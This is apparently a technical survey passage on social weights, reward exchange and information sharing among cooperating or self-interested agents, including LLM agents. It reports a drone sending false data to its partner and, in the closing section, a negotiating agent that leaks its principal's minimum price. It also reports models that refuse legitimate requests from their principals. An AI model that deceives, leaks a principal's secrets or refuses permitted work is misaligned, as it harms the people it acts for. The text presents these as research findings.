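Hogg and Jennings plotted individual results for one chief with a social tendency. It did very badly when bulldozers were scarce, which is hard to explain. They suggest that it badly needed the help it asked for, but that its colleagues judged they would lose too much by lending. Yet chiefs with these weights should lend readily, and the park as a whole did fairly well under them. The plotted chief may have faced worse fires than the others.

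Hogg and Jennings then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the chiefs selfish. Balanced chiefs coped better than selfless ones because they refused to lend when their own loss would exceed the borrower's gain. A few selfish chiefs improved a selfless group because they asked for bulldozers that had been sitting idle. With more selfish chiefs, too few lenders were left and the results got worse.

### Changing the weight while the system runs

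In a second experiment, a controller chose each chief's social weight, which colleagues the chief should ask and which colleagues' payoffs to include in the calculation. It based these choices on how many bulldozers the chief had, the weather, how dangerous the fire was and whom the chief had already asked. When a fire was spreading fast, for example, a chief could consider only a few colleagues and start work sooner.

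The controller beat both the fixed balanced and selfish weights at every level of resources. In some conditions, an individual chief lost almost 50% less land. The park as a whole also lost less.

The experiment does not separate the effect of changing the weight from the effects of the other two changes. Balanced chiefs already had the right goal for the park, so much of the improvement probably came from faster decisions and fewer hopeless requests. A designer could check this by running the controller with the weight held constant.

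Hogg and Jennings also let the chiefs learn whom to ask. Each chief kept a running score for every colleague, based on how much land that colleague's answers had saved, and asked those with high scores more often. This reduced losses further at every level of resources. Trying out more colleagues at random mostly made things worse, especially when bulldozers were scarce, because the fire spread while the chiefs were asking. A single learning chief among selfish ones gained little because it had no helpful colleagues to find. The chiefs did not learn the social weight itself.

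### When loyalty costs the group money

Glass and Grosz (2003) found in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* that a moderate weight could be better than a high one. They simulated 12 agents that maintained a computer network for 52 weeks, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Every week the group had 400 tasks, and agents received between 250 and 350 offers of outside work. Outside jobs paid more on average than group tasks, but an agent had to abandon an assigned task to take one.

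If a colleague was free and able to do the abandoned task, it took over. Otherwise nobody did the task. Either way the group incurred a penalty, which was larger if the task went undone, and the 12 agents shared it equally. An agent that often abandoned tasks also received less valuable ones later.

Each agent weighed its expected income against "brownie points", a private score for loyalty. The rules for the score were:

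- **Staying:** add the value of the outside job ÷ the value of the group task.
- **Leaving:** subtract the value of the group task² ÷ the value of the outside job.

As the weight on brownie points rose from 0 to 1, agents abandoned fewer tasks and the group earned steadily more from its own work. Total income, which includes income from the outside jobs, peaked at a weight of about 0.3 and then fell. The differences in total income between 0.3 and the neighboring weights were within the margin of error.

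This happened because very loyal agents turned down outside jobs worth more than the harm of leaving. Suppose a group task is worth 50, an outside job is worth 80, and the penalty for leaving is 10 when a colleague is free. If the agent stays, the two agents earn 50 between them. If it leaves, its colleague earns the 50 and the agent earns 80, for a total of 120 after the penalty, so the group is better off by 70. But the agent gains 1.6 brownie points for staying and loses 31.25 for leaving, whether or not a colleague is free.

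So brownie points are an imperfect substitute for the group's welfare. An agent that gave that weight to the total income of all 12 agents instead would have taken the outside job in this example, and would have stayed in cases where leaving did more harm than good. The fall in income above 0.3 is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding loyalty for its own sake than against giving a high weight to the group's actual result.

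The peak also depended on how busy the agents were. It appeared when the group had ten tasks per time slot, leaving only two of the 12 agents free. With two or six tasks per slot, total income seems to have been highest at a weight of zero and was roughly the same over a wide range of weights above that, perhaps because a free colleague could usually take over. Glass and Grosz conclude that designers can often choose the weight by how many broken commitments they will tolerate, without losing much income.

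Agents that knew when the project would end became less loyal as the date approached, because they had less future work to lose. In the final week they abandoned nearly three times as many tasks as agents without an end date. Glass and Grosz recommend not telling agents how long the group will last.

### How much of its reward an agent can keep

A designer can often calculate the smallest social weight that makes cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the agents agree in advance that each will keep a share s of its payoff and divide the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues call this reward exchange:

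payoff after exchange = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × average payoff of the others

This is the weighted sum from the start of the section, with s = 1 − w, except that the agents actually exchange payoffs. A single owner can make the exchange by adjusting the agents' scores, but separate owners need a binding agreement and a currency they all value equally.

The self-interest level is the largest share each agent can keep while cooperation still pays for everyone, whatever the others do. In the pool game, giving a unit changes the giver's payoff after exchange by:

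−0.5s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − s

The agent does better by giving if s is below one half, and is indifferent if s is exactly one half. The table shows the payoffs when the other three agents give.

| Share each agent keeps | Payoff if this agent gives too | Payoff if it keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exchange) | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 (team reward) | 2.00 | 1.75 |

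Under a full team reward, each of the four agents keeps a quarter of its own reward. This works, but it dilutes each agent's own result more than necessary. For any public goods game of this kind, the self-interest level is the multiplier divided by the number of agents. With ten agents and the same multiplier of two, each can keep 0.2 of its own reward, compared with 0.1 under a team reward.

The same method works for the shared server, where five agents each ask for 4 or 8 units of computing power. Each agent must prefer asking for 4 whatever the others do, and this is hardest to achieve when the other four already ask for 8. Asking for 8 then gains the agent 0.77 units and reduces the others' total by 1.88, or 0.47 each on average. The agent prefers to ask for 4 if 0.77s is less than 0.47(1 − s), which means that s must be below about 0.38. When the others ask for 4, s can be as high as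 0.44. The designer has to use the lower limit to get restraint in both cases, but it is still well above the 0.2 of a team reward.

### Who should share with whom

Willis and colleagues use two three-player dilemmas to show that sharing equally with everybody can be wasteful. In both, an agent gains 1 for itself by not cooperating and provides benefits worth 3 by cooperating. In the first game, the 3 is split equally between the other two players. In the second, the players form a ring and the whole 3 goes to the next player.

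With equal exchange, each agent can keep up to 3/5 in either game. In the ring, however, an agent can hand its share only to the player whose cooperation benefits it. Each agent can then keep up to 3/4, because none of the shared payoff goes to a player who has no influence on it. The advantage grows with the size of the group:

| Number of agents | Share kept with equal exchange | Share kept in the ring with targeted exchange |
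|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Many real systems fall between these two games, with each agent affecting its neighbours most. Willis and colleagues modelled this as a circle of agents in which each agent's influence halves with every step of distance. With the same payoffs, an agent that shares with its two immediate neighbours can keep at least 3/7 of its payoff, however large the circle. For irregular games, they provide a program that finds the best pattern of sharing. The program took 86 seconds on a laptop for a 17-agent game, but each extra agent roughly triples the time.

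Reward exchange has limits even when the shares are set correctly. If a job goes best when exactly two of three identical agents do it, equal sharing gives all three the same incentives, so it doesn't determine which one should hold back. Agents' separate owners may also refuse to agree to an exchange, since an owner that expects the others to cooperate anyway may do better by keeping its whole payoff and taking advantage of them.

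### Finding the level by training

Few practical systems have a payoff table from which to calculate the level. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents. They first trained the agents on their own rewards, so that they learned selfish habits, then lowered the share each agent kept step by step as training continued. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they measured.

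In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples. Apples grow back faster when more remain in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never regrows. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but none grow unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. The table gives the group's average total reward at the end of training for the shares near the estimated level.

| Share each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
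|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. A team reward for seven agents corresponds to 0.14, so agents could keep about twice as large a share of their own rewards. At a share of 0.29, an agent values its own apple as much as two and a half apples picked by one other agent. The levels are rough estimates from five training runs per setting.

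In a recorded run of Clean Up, the selfish agents cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to pick them. After training with exchange, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, but received a share of everybody else's.

A single owner could just use a team reward. One reason to let agents keep more of their own reward is the credit problem, since each agent then gets a clearer signal about its own actions. When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had never met other agents before, those trained at the estimated level got the best results in both environments, ahead of those with a team reward. This is encouraging, but a comparison in two small games isn't conclusive.

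A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, shows why the designer should check for a social dilemma first. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones, and the game is not the social dilemma it resembles. The agents did not learn this in ordinary training, and learned it only when Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others gradually. Better training solved the problem, whereas reward exchange slightly worsened the results and the higher social weight only made each agent's reward harder to interpret.

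In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never collected as much as one agent working alone, even with a full team reward. They would all have been better off if one agent had harvested while the other six did nothing, and all seven had shared the harvest.

### Why more altruism can make the worst case worse

One might expect the price of anarchy to fall as agents give more weight to the group. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, show that it depends on the game. They write α for the weight on the group's total cost:

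score = (1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

The table gives the price of anarchy for the worst possible game of each type, when every agent has the same weight and settles on one definite choice. Lower scores are better. An agent is selfish at α = 0 and has a fully collective goal at α = 1.

| Type of game | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion: agents choose sets of resources that slow down steadily with use | (5 + 4α) ÷ (2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
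| Cost-sharing: n agents split the fixed cost of what they use | n ÷ (1 − α) | n | 2n | No limit |
| Utility: agents add resources that bring the group diminishing benefits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple congestion: every agent picks one resource from the same list | 4 ÷ (3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

A cost-sharing example shows how altruists can stay with a more expensive service. Four agents use an old data service that costs 7 a day in total, however many agents use it. A new service does the same job for 1 a day, and the users of each service split its cost. The table shows the choice facing one agent with α = 0.5.

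| What happens | Agent's own cost | Group's total cost | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four stay with the old service | 1.75 | 7 | 4.375 |
| This agent moves alone | 1.00 | 8 | 4.5 |
| All four move | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |

A selfish agent moves because it would pay 1 instead of 1.75. The other three then pay more for the old service, so they follow, and the group's cost drops from 7 to 1. The altruist stays because, if it moved alone, the group would have to pay for both services, and it weighs that extra cost heavily enough to outweigh its own saving. No single move looks worthwhile, even though a joint move would save the group 6 a day.

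With a fully collective goal, the agents would stay however expensive the old service became, since moving alone always adds 1 to the total, so the price of anarchy has no limit at α = 1. The game with options A and B has the same problem, and communication solves it in the same way. In this example, one half-altruistic agent trying the new service by chance would also be enough, because the other three would then prefer to follow.

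In other games, a little altruism removes a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose between server A, where a job takes as many minutes as there are agents using it, and server B, where a job always takes 2 minutes. If both use A, each waits 2 minutes. A selfish agent has no reason to move to B, where it would also wait 2 minutes. But its move would cut the other agent's wait to 1 minute, so an agent that gives any positive weight to the total wait will move, and the total falls from 4 minutes to 3.

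The server and data-service examples differ in whether agents can improve the group's result one at a time. In the server example, a single move helps immediately. In the data-service example, the first move harms the group's result and the benefit comes only once every agent has moved, so a high social weight keeps agents from making that first move.

These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, which a real system may never reach. The best equilibrium tends to improve with altruism. Chen and colleagues prove that in congestion games its total cost is at most 2 ÷ (1 + α) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises. For four agents in a cost-sharing game, the corresponding limit falls from 2.08 to 1. More altruism makes good outcomes available, but the agents may need help to find them. Agents that choose at random can also lose the benefit, since in simple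 congestion games their price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2, whatever the social weights.

Giving others more weight than oneself is riskier. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) studies congestion games in which an agent can give each of the others a different weight. If no agent gives another more weight than itself, the worst equilibrium is at most 17/3 (about 5.7) times as bad as the optimum. If even one agent does, this ratio has no upper bound.

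The same happens in simple congestion games. Bilò cites results by Caragiannis and colleagues, who put the weight on the sum of the others' delays. The price of anarchy falls from 1.33 at a weight of 0 to 1 at 0.5, where an agent counts everyone equally, then rises to 1.33 at 0.7 and 3 at 0.9. Agents with high weights accept long delays to spare others short ones, much as the selfless fire chiefs let their own land burn.

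### Setting the weight of a language model

Researchers have tried to use the prompt to set a language model's social weight, which has no parameter of its own. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses as an angle how much a person values others' rewards relative to their own. At 0° only one's own reward counts, at 45° one's own reward and the others' average count equally, and at 90° only the others' average counts.

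*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) tested this in Port of Mars, a game in which players share the upkeep of a habitat while pursuing their own points. The researchers explained the measure to each model and assigned it an angle. The prompt had some of the intended effect, since players with selfish angles asked for more than they offered in trades far more often than players with generous ones. The effect on points was less clear at high angles, partly because a player could invest more in the habitat to make up for the damage it did.

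*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing to end the game for a larger share or pass and let the total grow. It reports that assigning models an orientation brought their behaviour closer to people's. That is useful for simulating people, but people don't always cooperate, so a designer who wants the best result for a group needs a different test.

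The names for these orientations can also mislead. The measure classes anyone between about 22° and 57° as prosocial, which corresponds to a weight w between 0.29 and 0.61. An agent at 30° therefore counts as prosocial, but its weight is 0.37, so it would keep its unit in the pool game, where giving requires a weight above 0.5.

Models may also differ in how selfish they are to begin with. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), researchers classified each move in a social dilemma by its effect on the agent and on the whole system. The models fell into two groups, one mostly egoistic and the other more willing to make sacrifices, and this division persisted when the researchers varied the prompts. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as the wording of its instructions.

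A designer can estimate the weight a model actually applies by having it play the pool game with different multipliers. Giving is worthwhile for an agent with weight w once the multiplier exceeds the number of agents times (1 − w). If a model in a group of four starts to give when the multiplier passes 3, its implied weight is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. If it starts at 2, the weight is 0.5. The test should include a multiplier of zero to detect the habitual giving that Huynh and colleagues found, because that habit would make the estimate unreliable.

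## Deciding which data the agents share

An agent that gives weight to other agents' payoffs needs data to predict how its actions will affect them. Accurate data that take few resources to obtain rarely hurt agents with a collective goal, but they can make every agent worse off when the agents are self-interested.

### Why free, accurate data cannot hurt a team

In economics, a team is a group whose members share one goal but control different actions and know different things. Ui (2008) notes in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that more information is always better for a team but can be worse for people with different goals.

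Suppose a team's best plan without some piece of data earns V on average. Once the team has the data, it can adopt a plan in which each agent's action depends on them. It can also agree to ignore the data and carry out the old plan, which still earns V on average. The best plan with the data therefore earns at least V on average.

This argument assumes that the data cost nothing, that the agents do not rely on false data, and that they can agree on a plan. Without agreement, new data can leave both agents worse off. In the game with options A and B, suppose both agents know only of B and earn 6 each. If they then learn of A and only one of them switches, both get 0.

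When goals conflict, agents may not keep an agreement to ignore the data, because an agent that breaks it may gain. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) proved in *Positive value of information in games* that everyone can benefit from more information if one outcome gives every agent its highest possible payoff. A common-interest game always has such an outcome. Bassan and colleagues also showed that for any set of possible payoffs without one, there is a game in which some agent does better when the players know less.

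Sharing data can hurt agents with a collective goal if rival teams also get the data. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives an example in which more information hurts every decision maker on every competing team.

### The hidden road

Six drivers travel from S to T, passing through either U or V. The cost of each segment depends on x, the number of drivers using it:

| Segment | Cost to each driver |
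|---|---|
| S to U, and V to T | 10x |
| U to T, and S to V | x + 50 |
| U to V, the hidden road | x + 10 |

While nobody knows of the hidden road, three drivers take each route and each pays 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83.

Now one of the drivers passing through U discovers the road. Its cost for going from S to U to V to T is 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But it is now the fourth driver on the segment from V to T, so the cost for each of the three drivers already there rises to 93. If everyone knows of the road, one of those three will also switch to it, lowering its cost from 93 to 92. Two drivers then use each of the three routes, and no driver can lower its cost by switching routes on its own.

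| Who knows of the road | Cost to each driver | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83 | 498 |
| One self-interested driver | 81 for that driver, 82 for two others, 93 for three | 524 |
| All six, self-interested | 92 | 552 |
| All six, with a collective goal | 83 | 498 |

A driver with a collective goal stays off the road, because using it would raise that driver's payoff by 2 but lower the others' combined payoff by 28. Partial concern for the others also keeps the first driver off the road if the social weight on their average payoff is above about 0.26.

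This is a version of Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician who showed in 1968 that an extra road can slow everybody down. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) takes its numbers from work by Kelly and points out that if the road had always existed but drivers didn't know about it, learning about it would slow them down as much as building it would.

In a second version, every driver knows about the road, but roadworks add 30 to its cost on half of all days. Drivers who can't tell which days expect the road to cost x + 25, so they avoid it and their cost is 83. If they learn which days from a daily bulletin, they avoid the road on those days and crowd onto it on the others, and their average cost rises to 87.5. A team could read the same bulletin and still keep its cost at 83.

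It also matters whether the others know that an agent has the data. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player loses by seeing the first player's move. Suppose two agents, A and B, want the same fast server. If A knows that B will see its choice, A can claim the server and rely on B to go elsewhere. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that such examples compare two different games. He proved that when both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot end up worse off, and the driver who alone knows of the hidden road does gain.

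### Which networks are safe

In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked when telling some drivers about more roads can increase those same drivers' delays. They assumed many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, all travelling from one starting point to one destination.

A network is safe from the paradox, whatever its roads cost, if it consists of one or more sections joined end to end and every route through a section has at least one road that no other route through that section uses. On any other network, some set of costs produces the paradox. The hidden-road network fails this test because, if traffic could use the hidden road in both directions, as the test assumes, the route from S through U to T would share its first segment with one route and its second with another, so it would have no road of its own.

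For software agents, this means a two-stage job with a choice of servers at each stage is safe, but adding a server that can do both stages makes it unsafe. One example from Acemoglu and colleagues has this layout, if we treat their roads as servers. There are two first-stage servers (A1 and A2), two second-stage servers (B1 and B2), and one server that does both stages (C). Group 1 has 3.25 units of work and knows about A2, B1 and C. Group 2 has 1 unit and knows about A1, B2 and C. Then group 1 learns about A1.

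| Servers used | Cost per unit of work | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, then B1 | (A2 load + 0.75) + 4/3 × B1 load | 0.75 | 0 |
| A1, then B1 | ½ × A1 load + 4/3 × B1 load | 0 | 1.5 |
| A1, then B2 | ½ × A1 load + 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | C load | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Everybody's cost rises from 2.5 to 2.75. Group 1 moves work to A1, which slows A1 down, so group 2 moves to C, where much of group 1's work is still running.

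The test is less strict if every other group already knows the whole network. Telling the last group everything is then safe as long as no two routes use a road in opposite directions. The server layout passes this test. A computer can check either condition quickly, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to pass the stricter one. If a network fails, sharing the data can do harm under some costs, so the designer still has to work through the actual costs.

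### How much detail to give

A designer can give agents a coarse measurement rather than all the data or none. *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2020) compares two levels of detail for internet users who choose the paths of their own traffic. At the first, users know only the current delay on each path. At the second, they also know how each link's delay grows with its load and how much traffic the others are sending, so they can calculate the split that is best for themselves.

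Full information helped when users chose between parallel links. In a standard example, one link has a constant delay and the other's delay grows in proportion to its load. The price of anarchy is 1.33 if users know only the delays. With full information, the paper's formula gives 1.04 for two users, 1.22 for ten and 1.32 for a hundred. A large user limits its traffic on the second link because adding more would slow the traffic it already has there, while a small user has little effect on its own delay.

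The result reverses in a ladder-shaped network. Suppose two users each send 1 unit of traffic over their own link, whose delay equals its load. Side links, each with a delay of one third of its load, let a user send traffic over its neighbour's link. The table shows each user's average delay, calculated from the model.

| | User 2 sends everything direct | User 2 diverts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
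| **User 1 sends everything direct** | 1.00 each | 1.25 for user 1, 0.92 for user 2 |
| **User 1 diverts a quarter** | 0.92 for user 1, 1.25 for user 2 | 1.08 each |

If users know only the delays, the detour looks no faster than the direct link, so nobody diverts any traffic and the result is the best possible. With full information, each user sees that diverting some of its traffic would speed up the rest, so both do it and end up worse off than if neither had.

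When delay is proportional to load, users' loss in a two-link ladder is at most 1/12, as in this example. The loss can reach a third when measured by the network operators' costs. Scherrer and colleagues also simulated Abilene, a real network with 11 nodes, using recorded traffic. Delay-only information brought the price of anarchy close to 1, and full information raised it by less than 4%. Delay-only information therefore performed slightly better, and it is also easier to provide because users can measure delays themselves.

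### Data about what the others contribute

Agents may also want to know whether the others are doing their share. *Information sharing may impede the success of environmental projects*, a pest-control study from 2020, models land managers who face a harmful species that moves between their properties. Each manager wants to keep their own treatment costs and damage low. The study compares three scenarios that differ in what managers know about their neighbours' true contributions and damage. Sharing this information can encourage managers to rely on their neighbours' efforts, which makes the overall treatment less effective.

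A likely reason is that neighbours do less when they can see a manager's work. A manager who expects this gets less benefit from treating its own land. In a related model, Lampert, Hastings and Sanchirico (2017), *Three paradoxical results for ecosystem management by multiple agents*, found that monitoring can reduce contributions and that uncertainty about the others' objectives can increase cooperation.

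Their model had no enforcement and no binding agreements, so its results may not apply to systems that have them. In the games that Zarov and colleagues ran, contributions stayed high when players could punish one another, and punishing the right player requires knowing who gave what. Contribution records are therefore most useful when low contributors face a consequence.

Messages can also help without any formal penalty. In one version of the social dilemma in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, adding a public message board cut antisocial actions by the model o1-mini from 23.4% to 12.2% and raised prosocial actions from 12.0% to 21.2%. However, one of the two kinds of antisocial action rose from 2.8% to 8.6%.

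### Getting self-interested agents to share

The only driver who knows about the hidden road has a travel time of 81. Telling the other five would raise that to 92, so the driver has good reason to keep quiet, or even to report that the road is closed. The drone in Huang and colleagues' simulation sent its partner false map values for a similar reason. Clarke (1983) found that pooling market data never benefits every firm in an industry unless the firms are then allowed to cooperate on strategy.

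Agents may withhold data even when sharing would benefit everyone, because the sender bears the cost and the receiver gets the benefit. Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, show that in a single round of such a game the only equilibrium is for nobody to share anything. Their remedy is a rating protocol for agents that meet repeatedly:

1. Each agent has a rating, which its neighbours can see.
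2. A tamper-proof program tells each agent how much to share with each neighbour. It recommends sharing more with highly rated neighbours.
3. An agent that follows the recommendation keeps or regains a high rating. One that doesn't may lose it, and then receives less data.

Sharing pays if every agent satisfies this condition:

δ × benefit of the data it receives ≥ cost of the data it sends

δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. The protocol reaches the group's optimum when the group's best sharing plan meets the condition for every agent.

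Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four agents that measure the same quantity. An agent that receives x units of data in total gets a benefit of 4x/(1 + x), and each unit it sends costs 1. The group does best when every agent receives 1 unit, which gives each a benefit of 2. If the agents form a ring, each sends half a unit to each of its two neighbours at a total cost of 1, so the condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. In a star, where three agents connect only to a central one, the central agent would have to send 3 units at a cost of 3 for a benefit of 2, so it would refuse. The protocol therefore has the central agent send less and the others send more. The best achievable result is then about 3.5% below the optimum.

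They also give a shortcut, which is that the protocol reaches the optimum if no agent has more than a certain number of neighbours. Their proof assumes that the group does best when everyone shares as much as possible, and the shortcut can fail otherwise. In this example, the limit at δ = 1 is three neighbours, which is exactly how many the centre of the star has. It is safer to check the condition for each agent.

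A simpler rule is tit-for-tat, in which an agent shares with a neighbour only if that neighbour shared with it last time. In the ring, tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 0.75. An agent that cheats one neighbour still gets data from the other, whereas an agent with a low rating gets data from neither.

Because the program that monitors the agents will sometimes make mistakes, permanent punishment would eventually stop all sharing. Xu and colleagues therefore lower a rating only with a certain probability and restore it after one round of compliance. In their simulations of networks with a few well-connected agents, the price of anarchy stayed at or below 1.05 even when monitoring was wrong 10% of the time. But the ratings measure only how much an agent shares, so an agent could keep a high rating while sending false data unless someone checks samples against another source.

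### What sharing costs a team

Language models working as a team have no motive to hide data from each other, and they may need to share it to succeed. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents that depended on each other's notes. Pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 trials with a shared store and in none of 50 with private stores. In a second implementation of the experiment, they succeeded in 47 trials with a shared store and in none with private stores. The agents wrote notes in every trial, so the difference came from whether they could read each other's notes.

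The result depended on the prompt and the model. When the prompt mentioned only that the store was persistent, GPT-6 Astra pairs succeeded once in 100 trials across both implementations. With the fuller prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 pairs also succeeded only once in 100 trials, because most of the agents had a partner that never wrote anything to the shared store.

Other models may write too much. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave agents a message board without telling them to use it. Among OpenAI's models, the average number of messages per run rose with capability, from zero for Luna to about 35 for Astra. Reading also uses up budget. If each agent posts five messages and reads everyone else's, ten agents do 450 readings and twenty do 1,900.

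Every message can also leak private data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks in systems where a coordinator directs other agents. The leak rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs. An audit of the final outputs alone would miss 41.7% of the violations. Keeping sensitive data away from agents that don't need it avoids this problem.

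Shared stores spread errors as well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that harmful content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. It also describes "memory contagion", in which a biased evaluation stored by one agent influences later agents that read it, even without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in a store that a single agent writes for itself, and cites a finding that the best models detect an outdated memory only about 55% of the time. If the store is shared, an error that one agent misses passes to the other agents that read it.

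Even accurate messages can do harm by making agents think alike. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the vote is right only 80% of the time. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) gives the matching formula for a search in which one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed with probability:

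1 − (1 − p)^k

If each agent succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of eight independent agents succeeds 83% of the time. If communication makes the eight behave like two independent groups, that falls to 36%.

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) measured this loss on 11 optimisation tasks, using mixed teams of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as teams of a single model. After agents read one another's full solutions, the average distance between their proposals fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly in one round. The table shows how interaction changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with independent work.

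| How the agents interacted | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Each revised the previous agent's solution | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solved, one reviewed, one refined | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| All debated one another's solutions | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| All worked alone, then one combined the results | +0.012 | +0.016 |

The models are old, the effects are small, and none of the teams reliably beat the best single-agent method. Much of the measured advantage of mixing models came from one task. The pattern still makes sense, because copies of one model have little variety to lose.

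Feedback helped when it identified a fault that was easy to repair. In a packing problem with a weight limit, debating teams of different models produced a valid answer in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for single-model teams. In a number puzzle where the broken rule was hard to locate, the mixed teams produced no valid answers, while single-model teams produced one in 6 of 10 runs.

Targeted messages can preserve more variety. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents request help from particular peers when they need it. On AppWorld, a set of app-based tasks, these agents explored more varied paths than agents working alone and covered about as much ground. *ExComm* (2026) tells only the agents involved in a disagreement how it was resolved. It kept the agents' reasoning more varied than general debate did.

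Giving all agents the same information sometimes works better than giving each agent separate information. Ui discusses a result by Crémer that this happens exactly when a stronger action by one agent makes a stronger action better for the other. Two robots lifting a table should act on the same height measurement, even a slightly wrong one, because unequal lifting tips the table. But two robots searching a building gain more from separate clues.

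### Choosing what to share

The following procedure works through one piece of data at a time.

1. Name the decision that the data could change. If there is none, don't share them. A delivery robot may need to know when the charger will be free, but not which customer another robot is visiting.
2. If the agents have different goals, work out what each would do with the data once the others have them too. Compare everyone's payoff before and after, as in the hidden-road example. If the group loses, withhold the data, give less detail, or restrict the harmful action.
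3. Start with the least detail that supports the decision. Try a delay before a full traffic model, or a specific fault before a complete solution.
4. Send the data only to agents whose decisions depend on them. Give the same data to agents that must match their actions, and let agents that should explore separately request help when they need it.
5. Where several answers are possible, collect independent proposals before anyone sees another's. Ann and colleagues recommend ranking them with an automatic checker, allowing critique only if the checker can point to specific faults, and testing the winner with a stricter check.
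6. If the agents have different owners, compare what each gains from sharing with what it pays. Adjust the amounts or add ratings where an agent would lose, and check some of the data for accuracy.
7. For a shared store, record who may read each entry, where it came from, whether a newer entry replaces it, and which agents have received it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system built on these controls. Tests of it traced every entry's origin, but also found a gap in the access limits and a case in which removing duplicates could prevent the system from noticing a contradiction, so the controls themselves need testing.
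8. Run the same tasks with private data, targeted sharing and full sharing. Count the messages, private details leaked and errors copied, as well as the group's result. Choose full sharing only if it beats targeted sharing by enough to justify those costs.

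## When agents should keep separate goals

Most of the designs so far move agents towards a collective goal, but an agent should sometimes keep its own goal, even if the group's total would be as high or higher without it.

Suppose the owner of a used car will accept no less than $12,000, and a buyer will pay up to $14,000. A sale at any price in that range makes the two of them $2,000 better off in total, so two agents that maximise this total have no reason to prefer one price to another. The owner prefers a higher price, because she gains nothing from a sale at $12,000 and the whole $2,000 from a sale at $14,000. An agent selling the car for her could therefore accept $12,000 and fully achieve the collective goal without benefiting her.

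### Agents that act for different people

People who act for others already have legal duties to them. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises the duties set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American legal reference work. An agent must act loyally for the benefit of its principal (the person it acts for), stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent. Giving weight to the other side's payoff conflicts with the duty of loyalty unless the principal has agreed to it.

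Language models can fail in this role because their usual task is to help whoever is talking to them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car sale. The seller asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks the agent for the lowest price she would take, and it tells him. He then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

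Li and Shi built a test of such situations and ran 13 models through 36 of them, each under three prompts. Nine models failed their principals in less than a fifth of the runs. Three hardly ever leaked anything but failed in more than half of the runs because they refused legitimate requests, such as a seller's request for a summary of her own notes.

| Group of models | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
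|---|---|---|
| Nine that failed least | 14% of runs | 12% of runs |
| Three that failed most | 67% | 3% |

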